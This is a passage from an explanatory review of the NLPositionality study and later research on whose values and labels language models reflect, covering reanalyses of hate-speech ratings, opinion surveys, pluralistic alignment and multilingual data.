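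The evidence is also too thin to confirm the imagined example that opens the paper, though it may well be right. In the example, Perspective API works better for Carl, an American, than for Aditya, an Indian, because it misses insults such as "presstitute", a term of abuse for journalists. In the paper's data, the API's r was 0.33 for English-speaking countries and 0.20 for West and South Asia, the sphere that includes India. The second figure is based on 116 ratings, and the correction brings both to about 0.35.

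The correction depends on α, which is uncertain when calculated from a few dozen items. It also treats all disagreement within a group as random error, when some of it reflects real differences of opinion. It can show that a gap may be due to noise, but it can't produce a reliable new ranking.

### A reanalysis with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new volunteers. The closest work is a reanalysis by Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They combined 4,417 of NLPositionality's hate-speech ratings with four other datasets on offensive language, for a total of about 220,000 annotations. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small open model Solar label the same texts.

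They tested the gaps between groups directly, which the original study did not do. They used a test for comparing two correlations that share a variable, here the model's answers. They also recalculated each gap on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much it varied.

Most of the gaps that Alipour and colleagues examined in the NLPositionality ratings could be due to chance. For GPT-4o mini, the 95% interval for the difference in r was −0.11 to 0.03 between men and women, and −0.10 to 0.06 between Asian and White volunteers. Alipour and colleagues cite the original study as evidence that models agree best with Asian Americans, and find that this doesn't hold across datasets. The original study gave little support for that pattern, since GPT-4's r was 0.39 with Asian Americans and 0.38 with White volunteers.

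The gap between Black and White annotators was the only difference that went in the same direction in all five datasets. GPT-4o mini's correlation was r = 0.41 with Black volunteers and 0.66 with White ones, and Gemini showed a similar gap. The original GPT-4 had shown almost no such gap on hate speech (0.37 to 0.38), so the newer result doesn't replicate the older one.

The size of this gap depends on the method. When Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its average, the evidence from the NLPositionality ratings weakened for GPT-4o mini and was not statistically significant for Gemini. They also didn't correct for noise, and Black volunteers were the smallest of the four ethnic groups. The correction above would cut GPT-4o mini's gap from 0.25 to about 0.12.

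They avoided this problem in a second analysis of individual ratings from all five datasets. The models chose exactly the same label as the human annotator about 60% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the odds of a match were 7% lower with a Black annotator than with a White one, and 11% lower after controls. From 60%, an 11% drop in the odds would reduce the match rate to about 57%. For Gemini, the difference was smaller and disappeared after controls.

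The controls included how much annotators disagreed about a text, how readily each annotator saw offence, and how closely each annotator agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity. A statistical model with only demographics and the choice of dataset explained very little of the variation in matches (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means it explains nothing). Adding the controls raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these factors matter more than demographics. Part of the improvement is automatic, however, because no single answer can match all the annotators when they disagree about a text.

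They left out non-binary people, who had given too few ratings, and didn't test country or native language. No one has yet independently checked the language gap, which the original data support best.

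## What does this imply for building AI that serves people with different values?

If the skew reported in NLPositionality is general, other methods should find something similar in newer models. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who ask language models opinion-survey questions and compare the answers with people's. Their results show a Western tilt, but its size depends heavily on how they ask the questions.

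### Models' answers to opinion surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 US poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Tuning on human feedback, which is meant to fit models to people's wishes, had moved the models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of one model from Anthropic, where the researchers worked, with those of people in different countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

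A much newer test comes from Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model each question 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and scored how close it came to each person's:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

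If a person picks option 2 of six and the model picks option 5, the score is 0.5. Swedes had the highest average score across all questions and models, and Bulgarians had the lowest. The gap was 0.09, or about half an option per question on a six-option scale. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and women scored 0.01 higher than men. People who felt most comfortable on their income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable. More educated people also scored higher.

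The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, so Bulgaria's smaller share of rich graduates doesn't fully explain its low score. Religious people's lower scores may partly reflect the choice of questions. Some were about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights.

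The models differed from one another more than the groups did, with average scores from 0.58 to 0.75. The two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so a high score can reflect cautious answers as well as shared values.

### How much depends on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such scores often reflect the design of the test. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than a typical difference between countries in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

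Khan and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues in which GPT-4o was forced to choose between lives in different countries and seemed to value some above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

They don't conclude that these evaluations are worthless, and they acknowledge that their own experiments were limited. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and look for ways their own results could fail. Wightman and colleagues used only one question format, so the small gaps they found are open to this criticism. But the pattern across groups was similar for ten models from four companies, and erratic answers alone would be unlikely to produce that.

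### Opinions, labels and advice

Surveys ask a model for its opinions, while NLPositionality examines how a model labels particular cases. Labeling is closer to much of the work models do. A moderation system, for example, has to decide whether a post is hateful but never has to give an opinion on marriage. Surveys have the advantage of large, carefully drawn samples, whereas NLPositionality relied on volunteers. However, the best-known survey questions and their published results are probably in models' training data.

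Comparisons of newer models' labels with people's give a less clear picture than the surveys. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), Brown, Atreja and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on NLPositionality's hate-speech ratings and three other sets of labels. On the NLPositionality ratings, the models agreed slightly less with White, male and college-educated volunteers, the reverse of what the 2023 paper's main finding would suggest. Some of these differences reversed in the other datasets. All were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. As in the reanalysis by Alipour and colleagues, the best predictor of a mismatch was how much people disagreed about the text.

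The groups in this analysis are crude. Brown and colleagues count 296 volunteers as white and 766 as non-white. But in the original hate-speech data, white volunteers gave more ratings than all other ethnic groups combined. The "non-white" group therefore probably includes people outside the United States, who never saw the question about ethnicity. Brown and colleagues also didn't test country or native language, where the original evidence is strongest.

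In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. For Nigeria, the gap was 1.85 points.

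Those numbers are hard to interpret because they compare an AI judge's score for a piece of advice with a national average on a survey question. The benchmark also rates Japan as more individualist than the United States, which may be why Japan was the only country where the advice seemed too collectivist. Comparing each model's advice across languages avoids this problem. For users who named the same country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist.

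There is fairly good evidence, including from 2026 models, that models' stated opinions tilt Western, but only weak evidence that models label offensive text the way one gender or ethnic group does.

### What Santy and colleagues recommend

Santy and colleagues want researchers to record the choices they make and to state their own positionality, if necessary after a paper's acceptance so that reviewers don't learn who wrote it. They don't call for a neutral dataset because they doubt that one is possible. In their own statement, they say that all five lived in the United States and came from Europe, India and the United States. They also say that their taste for quantitative methods leads them to assume that positionality can be measured and fixed.

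They also urge researchers to recruit annotators from more backgrounds, to publish who the annotators were, and to involve the communities that badly designed systems harm, for example through panels of people with first-hand experience. Later work suggests that even a few extra annotators can help. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), confidence intervals based only on GPT-5.2's offensiveness labels included the true value for an age group 11.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. Telling the model to answer as a member of the group raised this only to 13.3%. A method that added human labels, with more from groups the model predicted badly, reached 95% with about 26 labels from people over 50.

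They next recommend perspectivism. Suppose six of ten annotators call a sentence hateful. A majority vote records "hateful" and discards the other four answers, whereas a perspectivist dataset keeps all ten, so developers can see who disagreed and train models to represent the split. Santy and colleagues warn against averaging for the same reason, though they admit that NLPositionality itself averages within groups. The weak demographic effects in later studies make this problem more serious, because if gender only weakly predicts how someone will label a sentence, an average for "women" may describe few women.

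NLPositionality argues that inclusive technology doesn't have to mean one system that works for everyone. Its examples include MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names in African languages, and AfroLM, a language model for African languages. People building a small system for one community can make choices that would be wrong for others.

### Three forms of pluralism

These recommendations overlap with pluralistic alignment, but Santy and colleagues don't use that term, and others drew the link. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites NLPositionality and three other works as evidence that many models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. NLPositionality supports only part of that list. Santy and colleagues didn't ask about politics or wealth, and they found little difference between men and women.

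Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic. One of NLPositionality's disputed items, "Going to church to practice your religion", shows how the three differ. On a scale from −2 to +2, Christians rated it 1.33 on average ("It's good"), Buddhists 0 ("It's okay") and people with no religion 0.05. The spread of ratings among people with no religion shows that some thought it was good and others thought it was bad.

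| Form | What the model does | Its answer about going to church | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Many people think it good, others are indifferent and some disapprove | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested perspective | "Good" for a Christian, "okay" for a Buddhist | It may reduce a group to a stereotype |
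| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | "Good" in 60% of replies, if 60% of the population would say so | Someone must choose the population, and its harmful views come too |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The three forms suit different uses and can conflict. A model that copies a population's distribution of answers is useful for testing a survey, but a customer who asks the same question twice shouldn't get opposite answers.

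Prompting a model to answer as a particular group would also doesn't make its answers match the group's. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of Russians chose that answer. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, so the model went from about 30 percentage points too low to about 43 too high. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models. Even with prompts they had optimised on human answers, the models' answers differed from people's, on average, by almost twice as much as people's answers differed between countries.

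### Training for more than one view

Ordinary alignment training may make models less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with people's before and after such training. They used a distance that is 0 when the two have the same distribution. The distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They suggest this happens because learning to predict text rewards a model for giving each answer about as often as people write it, while training on preferences pushes it towards the answer that raters like best on average. These are small, old models, and the explanation needs testing on current ones.

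Some researchers now train models directly for pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with others tuned to particular communities, and needed a further model to merge their views into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single model on human feedback to give several perspectives, and reports that even a small model can learn this. Overton pluralism would then need much less computing power. This wouldn't solve the problem that Sorensen and colleagues measured, because a model can list three views without showing how many people hold each one.

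### What diverse data adds

Santy has also studied diversity in how people describe images, where their values matter less. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023; published at CVPR 2025) compared captions in seven languages for about 3,600 images, after translating them all into English. Three captions from different languages together mentioned an average of 4.35 objects, 46% more than the 2.98 in three captions from the same language. They also mentioned 66% more relations between objects, such as one standing behind another. Native speakers who checked a sample judged that the translations had kept 98% of the important information, so translation errors probably don't explain the difference.

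In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford, Santy and colleagues tested whether this variety improves a model. About a third of the captions in a raw web crawl are in English, but the usual quality filters keep proportionally more of these, so most of the remaining captions are in English. The team translated 128 million captions into English, filtered them again and trained a model to match images with text. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, accuracy was 31.6% with the original captions, 32.9% with the translated ones and 33.6% with both. With ten times as much training, accuracy was 41.4% with the original captions and 45.6% with both.

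The improvement came from including images that the ordinary filter had thrown away. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the images the filter had chosen and only translated their captions, accuracy fell to 30.4%. On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of common objects from around the world, training on translated captions raised accuracy by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa.

This is good evidence that data from more places can improve a model even for English-language tasks. A model can learn to recognise stoves in both Lagos and Boston because the correct label is the same in both places. But if two people disagree about whether a sentence is hateful, more data will describe their disagreement better without producing a label that suits them both.

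### Whose view should prevail?

The main objection to using studies like NLPositionality as a guide to design is that they measure disagreement but don't establish whose view a system should follow. One of the hate-speech items was "Literally anyone can be a shitty person, LGBT people especially!" Volunteers with a college or graduate education rated it as hate speech, and those who hadn't reached high school rated it as not hateful. LabintheWild admits minors, so some of the second group may have been children who missed the insult. Even if they understood it, their rating would be a poor reason to leave the post up.

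Santurkar and colleagues accept that matching a group's views can be undesirable, as with racist views, or impossible, as when a model would have to agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They therefore offer their test as a way to examine models, not as a score to maximise. Santy and colleagues likewise write that measuring a system's positionality doesn't mean endorsing it, and that researchers should still ask whether the system ought to exist. The measurement is still useful because a developer who trains on a single set of labels is already following somebody's view and may not know whose.

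Sorensen and colleagues go a step further and propose that developers state the rule by which they combine people's views. They imagine a jury of *n* people who each give a reply a score *u*, and a formula that turns the scores into one number:

w = [(1/n) Σ u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The value of α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. Suppose three jurors score one reply 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. At α = 0, the formula is a plain average, and the first reply wins by 6.3 to 5.7. At α = 1, it becomes the geometric mean. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score, and the second reply wins by 5 to 1. The formula makes the choice of weight visible, but no survey can determine the right α or who belongs on the jury. Sorensen and colleagues explicitly leave open whom AI should be aligned to.

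Specialised or steerable systems avoid some of these conflicts. Two people who ask for advice about an arranged marriage can each get an answer that takes their own values seriously. Content moderation on a shared platform is harder, because a post either stays up or comes down for everyone. Giving each community its own moderator still leaves disputes within each community, where a majority may accept insults that a minority has to read.
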